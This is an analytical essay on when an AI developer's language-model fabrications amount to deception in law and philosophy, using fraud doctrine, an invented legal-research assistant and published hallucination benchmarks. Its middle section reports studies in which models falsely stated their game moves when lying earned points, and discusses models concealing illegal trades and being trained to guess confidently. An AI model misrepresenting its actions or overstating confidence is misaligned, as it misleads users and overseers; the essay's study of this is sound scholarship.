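# When a Language Model's Falsehoods Count as Deception by Its Developer

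## False outputs, company fault and the argument to be tested

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a written request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. They answer most ordinary questions correctly, but they also produce false statements that read just like their true ones. The companies that build the models know this. A false answer is usually an error. The question here is when, if ever, it is also deception by the company, in the sense courts use when they hold a person or firm responsible for deceiving somebody.

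Lawyers sort wrongs by the wrongdoer's state of mind, or *mens rea* (Latin for "guilty mind"). Judges have been working out how to apply this idea to companies, which have no minds of their own, for more than a century. Most of that work predates products that generate text.

### How a fluent answer comes to be false

A language model learns from a vast body of text which words tend to follow which, then builds its answer piece by piece, predicting each piece from the request and what it has already written. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, explain that accuracy depends on how often the training text mentions a subject. Predictions about a frequently mentioned subject, such as Richard Nixon's misconduct, tend to be true, but on rarer subjects the model can fall back on a statistical best guess. An older version of ChatGPT falsely reported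 that Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley has written articles about trade secrets, and the link between the name and the topic may have been enough to produce the claim.

A false output like this, with no basis in the model's sources or training data, is a fabrication, more commonly called a hallucination. Fabrications are hard to spot because the model imitates the form of a real report as well as its content, including made-up quotations from made-up articles in reputable newspapers. Many systems now search for documents before they answer, which makes fabrications less common but doesn't eliminate them. *What are AI hallucinations?* (Furze, 2026) describes an OpenAI paper which argues that the usual tests for models encourage guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know".

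Scholars of public communication distinguish misinformation from disinformation. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) uses "misinformation" for any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the cause. Disinformation is the narrower class of falsehoods that somebody spreads on purpose. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with search results, cited an April Fools' joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Shao counts this as a new kind of misinformation, because Google did not intend to mislead anyone and the software has no intentions. That seems right in this case, but the two terms don't single out the case of a company that may not want to mislead anybody and still knows that its product will mislead thousands of people tomorrow.

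The company's role also matters. The developer trains and releases the model, a deployer builds a service on it, and the user asks the questions. Air Canada, for example, was the deployer of a website chatbot that misled a customer about bereavement fares, which led to a legal dispute. One firm can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

### The ladder of fault

The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal statutes, has the clearest account of the states of mind between accident and malice. Open Casebook's *Mens Rea* reprints the relevant section. The table gives the Code's tests for a harmful result and illustrates them with a roofer throwing old tiles into the street.

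| State of mind | Test | The roofer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The person should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, but is not | Never thinks about passers-by, though any careful roofer would |
| Recklessness | The person is aware of such a risk and consciously disregards it | Knows that people often walk below, and throws without looking |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Sees a packed street market below, wants only to clear the roof, and knows that a tile will hit somebody |
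| Purpose | The result is what the person is trying to bring about | Sees a rival below and aims |

For negligence and recklessness, the lapse must also be a gross departure from how a reasonable or law-abiding person would behave. Recklessness ranks above negligence because the person is aware of the risk. Knowledge requires a more likely harm than recklessness does, and purpose adds a wish for that harm. In the Supreme Court case *Borden v. United States*, Justice Elena Kagan explained that people at the two higher levels, purpose and knowledge, choose the harm with full awareness, while those at the two lower levels care too little about a risk (American Law Institute, *US Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*, 2021).

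The Code tests knowledge of an existing fact differently from knowledge of a future result. A person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. Foster (2021) reports in *Mens Rea*, a survey for the US Congress, that critics find the line between a "high probability" and a "substantial risk" unclear. The same problem arises in deciding which of the Code's mental states a developer had, because what a developer knows about its model's errors is usually a percentage. Many states have drawn on the Code, but it is not binding everywhere. Congress never adopted its scheme, and a federal commission once counted 78 different terms for states of mind in the main federal criminal title alone.

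### Scienter

The state of mind required for fraud is called scienter, and the classic English case on it is *Derry v Peek* (1889). In 1883 the directors of a tramway company told investors in a prospectus that the company had the right to run its trams by steam. But it needed the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department, which later refused except on parts of the line. The company failed. Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares, sued the directors for deceit, but the House of Lords ruled in their favour.

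Under the test set by Lord Herschell's opinion, a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or makes it recklessly, not caring whether it is true. Carelessness is not enough. Herschell reviewed the evidence of each of the five directors and concluded that all of them had honestly believed the company could use steam, mostly because they took the consent for a formality. Two qualifications in the opinion bear on developers. The lack of any reasonable basis for a belief may be good evidence that the speaker did not really hold it. And a speaker who "had shut his eyes to the facts" is as fraudulent as one who knowingly lied.

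American securities law comes close to this. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court described scienter as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, and the federal appeals courts have accepted recklessness as well. Some of them set a high bar for recklessness. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Securities Knowingly and Recklessly*, uses the term "deliberate recklessness" for an extreme departure from ordinary care. Erickson (2024), in *Structural Scienter*, explains that the law requires scienter because companies would disclose less if every statement that turned out wrong exposed them to a fraud claim. Developers could fairly say the same about their own test results, since we want them to publish error rates.

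### An invented company

A hypothetical developer trains a model and sells it directly to lawyers as a research assistant. The assistant answers 1,000,000 questions a day, and 20,000 of those answers (2%) cite a court case that does not exist.

That 2% is the average fabrication rate, meaning the share of answers of a given kind that contain a fabrication, and the rate varies widely by type of question. Each day 10,000 of the questions concern obscure law, and the rate on those is 60%. They make up 1% of all questions but produce 6,000 of the day's 20,000 fabrications, and the rate on everything else is about 1.4%. A lawyer will probably get real cases in answer to a routine question, but is more likely than not to get a fake one when asking about obscure law. The testing team knows all these figures, yet the marketing team advertises "citations you can trust".

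The numbers are made up, but the problem does occur in practice. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York sanctioned a lawyer who had relied on fake citations from ChatGPT. Haber (2026) describes fabricated citations spreading through the collections of old briefs that lawyers reuse and then into court opinions, looking more legitimate with each repetition.

### Why a company's state of mind is a puzzle

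The usual way to decide whether this company has scienter about its slogan is to look for an employee who does. *Respondeat superior* ("let the master answer") is the rule that a company answers for wrongs its employees commit within the scope of their work. English courts were applying it to shipowners and their crews by the late seventeenth century, Erickson notes, and in 1909 the US Supreme Court extended it to crimes that require intent. Under American federal law, a court attributes the employee's act and state of mind to the company if the employee was acting at least partly for the company's benefit, even if company policy forbade the act. England's criminal law is narrower, and courts there look for a senior manager with the required state of mind, according to Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*.

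The rule works well when the person who makes the false statement knows it is false. If a salesman reads the test results and then tells a law firm that the assistant never invents cases, the company has committed fraud through the salesman. But if nobody in marketing has seen the results, the marketers are in roughly the position of the tramway directors, perhaps careless but honest. The testers know the truth but have told the public nothing. A court that examined each employee separately, as Herschell did with the directors, might find that none of them committed fraud.

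Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, points out that managers could therefore divide up the work so that no employee learns enough to be guilty. Some American courts have responded with the doctrine of collective knowledge, which treats a company as knowing the sum of what its employees know, but other courts doubt it. Erickson argues more generally that judges need a theory of what a corporate mind is before they can decide whether a company meant to defraud anyone, and the federal appeals courts have not agreed on one.

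AI adds a further difficulty, because no employee writes the fake citations. Petrin (2026) thinks the existing rules of corporate liability can mostly adapt, but that rules requiring a distinct human fault become harder to apply as systems grow more opaque and autonomous. The model cannot supply that fault, because it is not an employee and has no guilty mind for a court to attribute to anyone.

### The argument

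The case for saying that the developer deceives can be put in four premises.

1. The falsehood is the developer's own representation.
2. The developer knows that its model fabricates.
3. Knowing of the tendency and leaving it unremedied is a culpable state of mind about the falsehoods that result.
4. That state of mind belongs to the company, and not only to scattered employees.

Therefore the developer deceives.

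The conclusion depends on all four premises, but some are more secure than others. Premise 2 is the easiest to grant. Researchers routinely "red-team" models, attacking them on purpose to find their faults, and Henderson and colleagues list fabrication among the faults red-teamers look for. Developers also discuss the problem publicly. In August 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5, then its newest model, as "significantly less likely to hallucinate" than earlier ones. This is a reliability claim, a developer's statement about how accurate its own product is. It also acknowledges that the model still hallucinates.

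Premise 1 is harder, partly because the invented company has put out two different kinds of falsehood. The first is the slogan, which people wrote and the company published, so it is the company's representation just as the prospectus was the directors'. Whether the slogan is false is more open to argument. 98% of answers contain no fake case, and a marketer might call that trustworthy, though the obscure-law figure makes this hard to defend. The second kind is the fake citations, which are plainly false, but no employee wrote or read them, and the user's question helped to produce them. An argument that succeeds for the slogan may well fail for the citations.

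The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The testing team can forecast tomorrow's 20,000 fabrications about as confidently as the roofer above the market can forecast an injury, but it cannot identify any of them in advance. It is unclear whether the team therefore knows of the falsehoods or only knows their rate. The word "unremedied" also needs careful interpretation. Henderson and colleagues find no easy or perfect technical fix, only ways to reduce the risk, and a developer that has tried those and still has a 2% rate is surely less culpable than one that never tried.

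Premise 4 requires a step from collective knowledge to collective intent. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026), by the law firm Covington, describes a hypothetical company that files a false certification with the government, where neither Employee A nor Employee B knows enough to recognize that it is false. Collective knowledge would credit the company with everything the two of them know, including the facts that make the certification false. Collective intent would go further and treat the company as having lied knowingly and willfully, although neither employee did. Covington objects that this could set a lower standard of guilt for companies than for individuals. The same step is missing in the invented company, where the testers' figures and the marketers' slogan together give the company good reason to doubt its advertising but do not show that it set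 out to mislead its customers.

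## Deception, lying, bullshit and honest error

Premise 1 is that a false output is the developer's own representation. Whether this is true depends on what counts as representing something, and on which wrongs require a speaker who knows, intends or believes something. A speaker must be sincere to make an honest mistake and insincere to lie, but a program that produces text may be neither.

### Lying and deceiving

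Philosophers do not agree on a definition of lying, but the most widely accepted one has four conditions, according to James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be there. Someone who sincerely says something false has only made an error.

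Philosophers usually define deceiving as intentionally causing another person to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Unlike a lie, which is still a lie if nobody believes it, a deception has to succeed. It also doesn't require a false statement. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Philosophers call a true statement meant to mislead a palter.

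Companies can also palter, or mislead people with true statements. If the invented company told a lawyer who works on obscure law that 98% of its answers contain no fake case, the figure would be correct, but 60% of the answers to that lawyer's questions would contain a fake case. Keeping quiet about the 60% would not be a lie by the standard definition, which requires a statement, but a company can still deceive people by staying silent.

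The fake citations do not meet the first two conditions in the definition of lying. On a commonly accepted account, to make a statement is to use an expression with the intention that the listener take it in a standard sense. No employee of the company used the words of the citation, and no employee believes the citation to be false, because none has seen it. The model did produce the words, but it is unclear whether a model believes or intends anything. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes a disagreement on this point. Some scholars think models have the causal connections to the world needed for beliefs or intentions, while others think models learn only patterns in the form of language.

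Some philosophers would loosen the definition. Seana Shiffrin counts people as liars if they assert a claim without qualification while having no view on whether it is true. Thomas Carson requires only that the speaker not believe the false statement, but the speaker must also warrant it, meaning promise or guarantee, openly or by implication, that it is true. Whether a statement carries a warranty depends on the setting. If two cynical negotiators each expect the other to misstate their final price, Carson thinks neither is lying when they do so, because neither is guaranteeing anything. Developers could similarly argue that chatbots carry no warranty when they display a notice warning of possible mistakes, as many do. But a company that also advertises "citations you can trust" has offered the guarantee again.

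### Deception in animals and models

Biologists also study deceivers whose intentions are doubtful or absent. Some harmless flies have the stripes of a wasp, and birds leave them alone because stripes usually mean a sting. The flies benefit from a signal that is false in their case, and biologists can call this deception without supposing that the flies intend anything. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, adapt this functional definition to language models. They count an output as deceptive if it contradicts a truth available to the model, from its training data or the conversation, and if a trusting reader who acted on it would help the model carry out its instructions.

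Taylor and Bergen tested 18 models on two-player games in which each player chooses option A or B and the points depend on both choices. The model chose first, then wrote a message to the other player before that player chose. A model that chose A but wrote that it had chosen B misrepresented its action. In Matching Pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a false message can benefit the model. In Stag Hunt, the two players do best by cooperating, and in Nihilism, every outcome is worth nothing. Taylor and Bergen also ran a version in which the other player chose first, so the message could have no effect.

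Every model misrepresented its choice in at least some conditions, and the models generally did so more often when doing so could earn them points. Nobody had told them to deceive. Models that reasoned better also tended to misrepresent more. Some of the models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 family, are now old, but this correlation gives no reason to expect that stronger models would have misrepresented less.

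Taylor and Bergen treat fabrication separately. A fake citation usually doesn't contradict anything the model has available, and it doesn't help the model follow the instruction to find a real case. Jones and Bergen distinguish strategic deception, which varies with rewards or instructions, from non-strategic deception, and they count fabrications as non-strategic. They concede that "incidental falsehoods" might be a better name for these. They still use "deception", partly because it is often hard to tell why a model produced a falsehood and partly because false information does damage whatever its cause.

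We could compare the developer, rather than the model, to the fly. The invented company profits when lawyers trust its citations, but most of those citations are real, and a lawyer fined over a fake case will probably cancel the subscription. Unlike the fly, which benefits from its false signal, the company mostly doesn't benefit from fake citations. It does benefit if lawyers think fake citations are rarer than they are, and the slogan encourages them to think so.

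Jones and Bergen think fabrications mislead people because of a mismatch between how closely a model's outputs track the truth and how closely users expect them to. A developer can reduce this mismatch by making the model more accurate or by telling users to expect less, so their explanation also lends some support to the slogan.

### Bullshit

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986, distinguishes bullshit from both lying and error. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter picks a statement because it suits some other purpose, without caring whether it is true. Frankfurt illustrates this with Fania Pascal's story about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. When Pascal, in hospital after a tonsil operation, said she felt like a dog that had been run over, Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she didn't know what such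 a dog feels like. Pascal wasn't lying, since she did feel awful. As Frankfurt reads the story, her fault was giving an overly specific description without caring whether it was accurate. A fabricated citation, with its court, year and page number, is overly specific in much the same way.

Bullshit can be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may be a perfect copy and is objectionable because of how it was made. He also thinks a bullshitter need not deceive people about the facts, or even about what he believes the facts to be. But the bullshitter always misrepresents what he is doing, because he passes himself off as someone trying to tell the truth.

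Three philosophers apply this account of bullshit to chatbots in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. They argue that a language model predicts plausible text without checking whether it is true. They conclude that the program is bullshitting even when it gets things right, because it cannot care about truth. They object to the word "hallucination" because a hallucination is a failure of a faculty that normally represents the world, and they think a language model never tries to represent the world. In a longer academic paper, they distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is trying to do. They are sure that chatbots produce soft bullshit, but their case for hard bullshit depends on more controversial views about whether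 a program can have intentions.

I doubt the argument settles much about developers. A thermometer can't care about truth either, and we don't fault it for that, because its makers built it to track the temperature. The better test is what a chatbot's makers built it to do, and on that point the argument is somewhat dated. Many systems now look up documents before they answer, and developers measure accuracy and advertise improvements in it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. A developer that measures how often its model fabricates and works to lower that rate plainly cares whether the model's answers are true.

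The philosophers' more useful point is their warning that treating programs as agents may shift blame away from the people who program and use them. If indifference to the truth is an attitude, we should look for it in people. In the invented company, the testers cared enough to count the fake cases, but the marketers wrote "citations you can trust" without asking for the test results. The marketers fit Frankfurt's description of bullshit rather well, and he named advertising as one of its classic sources.

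### Fraud and the confidence a speaker implies

The law of fraud comes close to Frankfurt's account of bullshit. In *Derry v Peek*, Lord Herschell treated not caring whether a statement is true as a case of not believing it, since someone who doesn't care can have no real belief either way. He reasoned that anyone who makes a statement for others to act on also vouches for their own belief in it, and he quoted an earlier judge who had said that a man who asserts facts about a subject he knows nothing about warrants "his own belief" in them. Such a speaker misleads people about himself as well as about the facts, much like Frankfurt's bullshitter. His statement can be fraudulent even if he didn't mean to cheat or injure anyone.

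Herschell added that the speaker must be conscious of not knowing. Without this limit, everyone who makes an innocent mistake would be guilty of fraud, because they are all ignorant of the truth in some sense. The House of Lords' decision is still the foundation of the English law of deceit.

American law puts the same idea in terms of confidence. The Restatement (Second) of Torts is the American Law Institute's influential summary of the rules that American courts apply to civil wrongs. Under its section 526, a misrepresentation is fraudulent in any of three situations:

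- The speaker knows or believes that the matter is not as they represent it.
- The speaker lacks the confidence in the statement's accuracy that they state or imply.
- The speaker knows that they lack the basis for the statement that they state or imply.

Suppose an estate agent tells a buyer, "I've been up there and the roof is sound." The agent has only seen a photograph, and the roof leaks. Even if the agent believed the roof was sound, the statement is fraudulent under section 526, because the agent knew that the inspection never happened.

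Fraud is narrower than bullshit in that a true statement isn't fraud, however little the speaker cared whether it was true. But it is also broader, because it can cover a speaker who does care. The estate agent cares whether the roof is sound and has an opinion about it, so Frankfurt's term doesn't obviously apply, but section 526 does. This matters for developers who defend themselves by pointing to their testing, which is good evidence that they care about the truth but also shows how much confidence they were entitled to express.

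Courts disagree about whether intent to deceive is a separate element of fraud. In an opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Misrepresentation*, Nebraska's highest court found that some of its own decisions listed an "intent to deceive" separately and others did not mention it. A developer that sincerely wanted its model's answers to be true has a better defence where courts require that intent, although consumer protection law often does not require it.

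### Who is speaking?

Section 526 and *Derry v Peek* both assume that we know who made the statement. For a chatbot's answer, that could be the model, the deployer or the developer.

The best-known ruling on this point is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

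Air Canada told the tribunal that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called it a remarkable submission. Rivers thought that the chatbot was just part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on it, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

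The ruling rejects the idea that the model is a speaker in its own right, at least legally, but it does not show that anyone deceived Moffatt. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a loss, but not dishonesty. The case therefore involves carelessness rather than fraud, a distinction Lord Herschell defended in 1889. He said there was much to be said for making company directors liable for careless statements in a prospectus, but he wanted Parliament to do it, because he thought that blurring carelessness and fraud would be harmful.

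The decision also carries limited authority. The legal scholar Steve Hedley called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial, in an email that Low (2024) answered on a mailing list for private lawyers. Low wondered what contract terms Air Canada had in mind and whether they would hold up against a consumer. The airline never gave the tribunal a copy of those terms, so the ruling is of little help in judging whether a disclaimer would have worked. Air Canada also provided no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so the ruling doesn't cover that either. Moffatt used the chatbot less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an employee may well have written its answer in advance. If so, the answer was easier to attribute to the airline than a sentence that a language model composed on the spot.

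Still, Rivers's reasoning fits a developer that runs its own service. OpenAI is responsible for the ChatGPT website just as Air Canada is responsible for its own. The reasoning fits less well when a developer only supplies a model to an airline. The airline decides what the chatbot is for and puts its name on it, and passengers take the answers to come from the airline and may not know who trained the model. So premise 1 is plausible when a company deploys its own model, as the invented company does, and doubtful when it only supplies one.

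### Can a company lie?

A language model's answer can be a company's representation without being a lie by the company. In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey proposes that a group lies if it states something it believes to be false and intends to be deceptive in stating it. This follows Lackey's definition of an individual lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, under that definition, being deceptive can consist of concealing information. A group can make a statement through a spokesperson who has the authority to speak for it.

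Lackey describes a tobacco company whose directors all believe that smoking is dangerous. For financial reasons, they agree to make it the company's official position that smoking is safe, and the company advertises it as safe. Lackey uses this example to argue against the theory that a group believes whatever its members jointly agree to treat as its view. If the theory were right, the company would believe its own advertisements and could not be lying. In another example, the managers of an oil company agree to announce that the chemicals they are using to clean up a spill are harmless. They haven't considered whether this is true and only want to counter bad publicity. Lackey regards this as group bullshit.

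The invented company's slogan is a group statement because the marketers have the authority to make it. It looks more like the oil company's announcement than the tobacco company's, since the people who wrote it didn't know it was misleading. We could call it a group lie only if we attributed the testers' knowledge to the company.

The fake citations don't fit Lackey's account nearly as well. A spokesperson intends to convey a message on the group's behalf, but it is doubtful that a model intends anything. Nobody at the company intends to convey the citation either. The company has no belief about the citation that anyone could trace to its members, so it can't believe the citation is false.

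### The answer and the reliability claim

A claim about reliability is much easier to attribute to a developer than one of its model's answers. People write the claim, other people approve it, and every customer reads the same words, whereas nobody at the company reads the assistant's answers before they go out. The Stanford entry on lying accepts that somebody can lie to the public in a magazine advertisement, so a claim can be a lie even when its audience is large and anonymous. A court can also compare the claim with the test results the company had when it published the claim.

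A plaintiff could argue that every fake citation is a fraud by the company. If the answers are the company's representations, and nobody there has read them, then nobody there believes them. Herschell said that a false representation made without belief in its truth is fraudulent.

This is too broad, since it would also make every misprint in a railway timetable a fraud. Herschell's requirement of conscious ignorance excludes the timetable, because the railway believes it has printed the right times. It doesn't so easily exclude the developer, which knows that nobody checks the citations. The developer's better reply is that its answers never implied that anybody had checked them. If lawyers understand that they are reading the output of a program that usually gets citations right, then an answer implies only that its citations are probably right.

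This reply seems good to me for most questions. Outside obscure law, about 98.6% of the assistant's answers contain no fake case, and a lawyer who gets one of the others has encountered an error. On obscure law, only 40% of answers contain no fake case, but the assistant presents the citations with the same assurance. Any natural reading of an unqualified citation implies more confidence than a 40% rate supports. Under section 526, the plaintiff would have to show only that the company lacked the confidence its answers implied, not that it knew which citations were fake. The plaintiff would still have to show that the testers' doubts were the company's doubts, which is the problem in premise 4.

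The reliability claim also matters because it affects how people read the answers. A lawyer who has seen "citations you can trust" will reasonably assume that the company stands behind each citation. If the company instead put a notice beside every answer on obscure law, saying that most such answers contain an invented case, the lawyer could infer very little from the same citation. Small print on another page would not have the same effect, for roughly the reason that Air Canada's link didn't.

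### Random errors and one-sided errors

A developer might object that fabrications aren't deception because they don't consistently favour any conclusion. Someone who deceives a lawyer wants the lawyer to believe something in particular, but the assistant will invent a case that favours landlords and later one that favours tenants. It is hard to see what plan this could serve.

A thought experiment in Shkolnikov (2026), *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, supports the objection. A program prints a statement about whether it will trade on insider information and whether it will admit this to the user, filling in each of the two blanks by flipping a coin. A quarter of the time, the statement is that it will trade and will not admit it. Nothing in the program selects concealment for its effect on the user, even though this output looks deceitful. Loading the coins to produce this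 combination more often wouldn't change that.

Chance plays a part in real models as well. Many systems choose at random among the likeliest next words, so a model may give the true continuation the highest score and still produce a false one. Shkolnikov argues that such an output doesn't show that the model favoured the falsehood. (Whether anything inside a model could count as its developer's knowledge is a separate problem.)

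Shkolnikov proposes comparing falsehoods in opposite directions to test whether a model produces them partly because misleading people is beneficial. A model can protect its gains by denying an illegal trade it made, but it gains nothing by confessing to a trade it didn't make. If it makes the false denial more often than the false confession, the benefit of misleading people is probably part of the explanation. If it makes both about equally often, the benefit probably isn't part of it.

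An assistant asked for a citation can err by presenting a case that doesn't exist, or by saying it found nothing when a suitable case was available to it. The usual tests for models encourage the first error because they give no credit for "I don't know", while a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average. Developers who train a model to do well on these tests are in effect training it to guess.

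The invented cases may be random in what they say about landlords and tenants, but they all overstate how well founded they are. That answers the objection under section 526, which covers a speaker who overstates their confidence or their basis for a claim, whatever the subject. But a consistent bias doesn't show that anyone intended to deceive, since the people who chose the tests may simply have used the ones that everybody else uses.

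Shkolnikov also compares a model to a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener may be deceived, but the deceptive strategy came from the script. If a model is overconfident, the next question is why its developer left it that way. Suppose the invented company tried a more cautious version that often replied that it could find no case. The number of fake citations fell, but customers liked the product less, so the company went back to the confident version. Its model would then be overconfident because overconfidence sells, and it would be hard to keep calling the result random error. Another company might have tried everything it could think of and found that no cautious version worked. The two assistants could give identical answers, so a court could only tell the companies apart by their test results and how they decided what to release.

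## What developers know about fabrication and what they can do about it

Real developers have test results much like the invented company's, and they publish some of them. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI also published an explanation of why models fabricate. This evidence makes premise 2 fairly secure. It also gives some idea of how much fabrication a developer could prevent and what the drawbacks would be.

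### Why training produces errors

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

Developers train a model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to imitate a huge body of text. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding good answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some errors statistically expected and that post-training often fails to remove them.

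Their argument about pretraining compares writing true statements with the easier job of recognising them. Suppose we mix true statements from the training text with an equal number of plausible false ones, and ask a program to sort them. A base model can do the sorting, because it assigns a probability to every possible statement. We choose a cutoff and count a statement as true if the model gives it a higher probability than that. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate when it writes is at least

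2 × (its error rate when it sorts) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − (its calibration gap).

The last two terms are usually small. The first is small because false statements far outnumber valid ones. A birthday, for example, has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The second, the calibration gap, is the difference between how often statements above the cutoff appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training text. Pretraining shrinks this gap, because a model with a large gap could imitate the text better just by rescaling some of its probabilities.

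If the training text never gives somebody's birthday, nothing in it distinguishes the true date from the false ones, so sorting them is guesswork, with an error rate of about 50%. Doubling that gives an error rate of nearly 100% when the model writes.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are using Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations that occur exactly once indicates how much remains unseen. A birdwatcher who has seen most of this year's species only once can expect to see many new ones. Likewise, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if every statement in the text is true. Real training text also contains errors, which the model may repeat.

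This would explain why the invented company's assistant does so badly on obscure law. It also means a developer can predict roughly where its model will fabricate before any user asks a question, by checking which subjects the training text covers thinly.

The proof doesn't show that fabrication is inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never fabricate if it used only a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Better models also remove the causes of some errors. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, but DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, spelled out the word and counted one D.

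### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training ought to teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think it often doesn't because developers tune their models to do well on tests, and most tests have no penalty for wrong answers. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target, *t*, and that a right answer should earn one point while a wrong one costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The table gives the average score for a guess, where "I don't know" always scores zero. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.)

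| Chance the guess is right | No penalty | Lose 1 point (50% target) | Lose 3 points (75% target) | Lose 9 points (90% target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The hypothetical company's assistant has a 40% chance of answering a question about obscure law without citing a fake case. It should answer such questions if wrong answers carry no penalty and decline them under any of the three penalties. A lawyer who may be fined by a judge for citing a fake case would presumably want a heavy penalty for wrong answers.

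Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, and their explanation suits the company because it puts much of the blame on tests that the whole industry uses. A developer can penalise wrong answers in its own training, but it can't change by itself the rankings that customers use to compare models. A more cautious model may therefore look worse than its rivals and lose sales, which gives the developer a commercial rather than a technical reason to leave the problem alone.

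### What the developers' own tests show

Developers publish "system cards", which describe how a new model performed in safety and accuracy tests. Simon Willison's *36 posts tagged "hallucinations"* quotes OpenAI's April 2025 card for its models o3 and o4-mini, which included results on PersonQA, a set of questions about people designed to provoke fabrications. The older model o1 gave wrong answers 16% of the time, and its successor o3 did so 33% of the time. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong, and said more research was needed to explain this.

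If those rates are shares of all questions, as they seem to be, we can work out how many questions each model left unanswered and rescore the models with penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Score with no penalty | Score losing 1 point | Score losing 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 47 | 31 | −1 |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 59 | 26 | −40 |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 36 | −12 | −108 |

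The newer model, o3, can answer more questions correctly than o1, but it also guesses far more often. It therefore outscores o1 easily on an ordinary test but falls behind when each wrong answer loses a point.

AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, covers more than 40 subjects and reports accuracy separately from a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model that doesn't know the answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. *GPT-5.5 hallucination rate* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy recorded on the test up to then, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The model therefore gave wrong answers to 86% of the 43% of questions it didn't get right, or about 37% of all the questions. *Behold Mythos!*, from deeplearning.ai, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later ranked first on the test for accuracy but fifteenth for avoiding wrong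 answers when it didn't know.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes a similar tradeoff. On factual questions it had to answer without looking anything up, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

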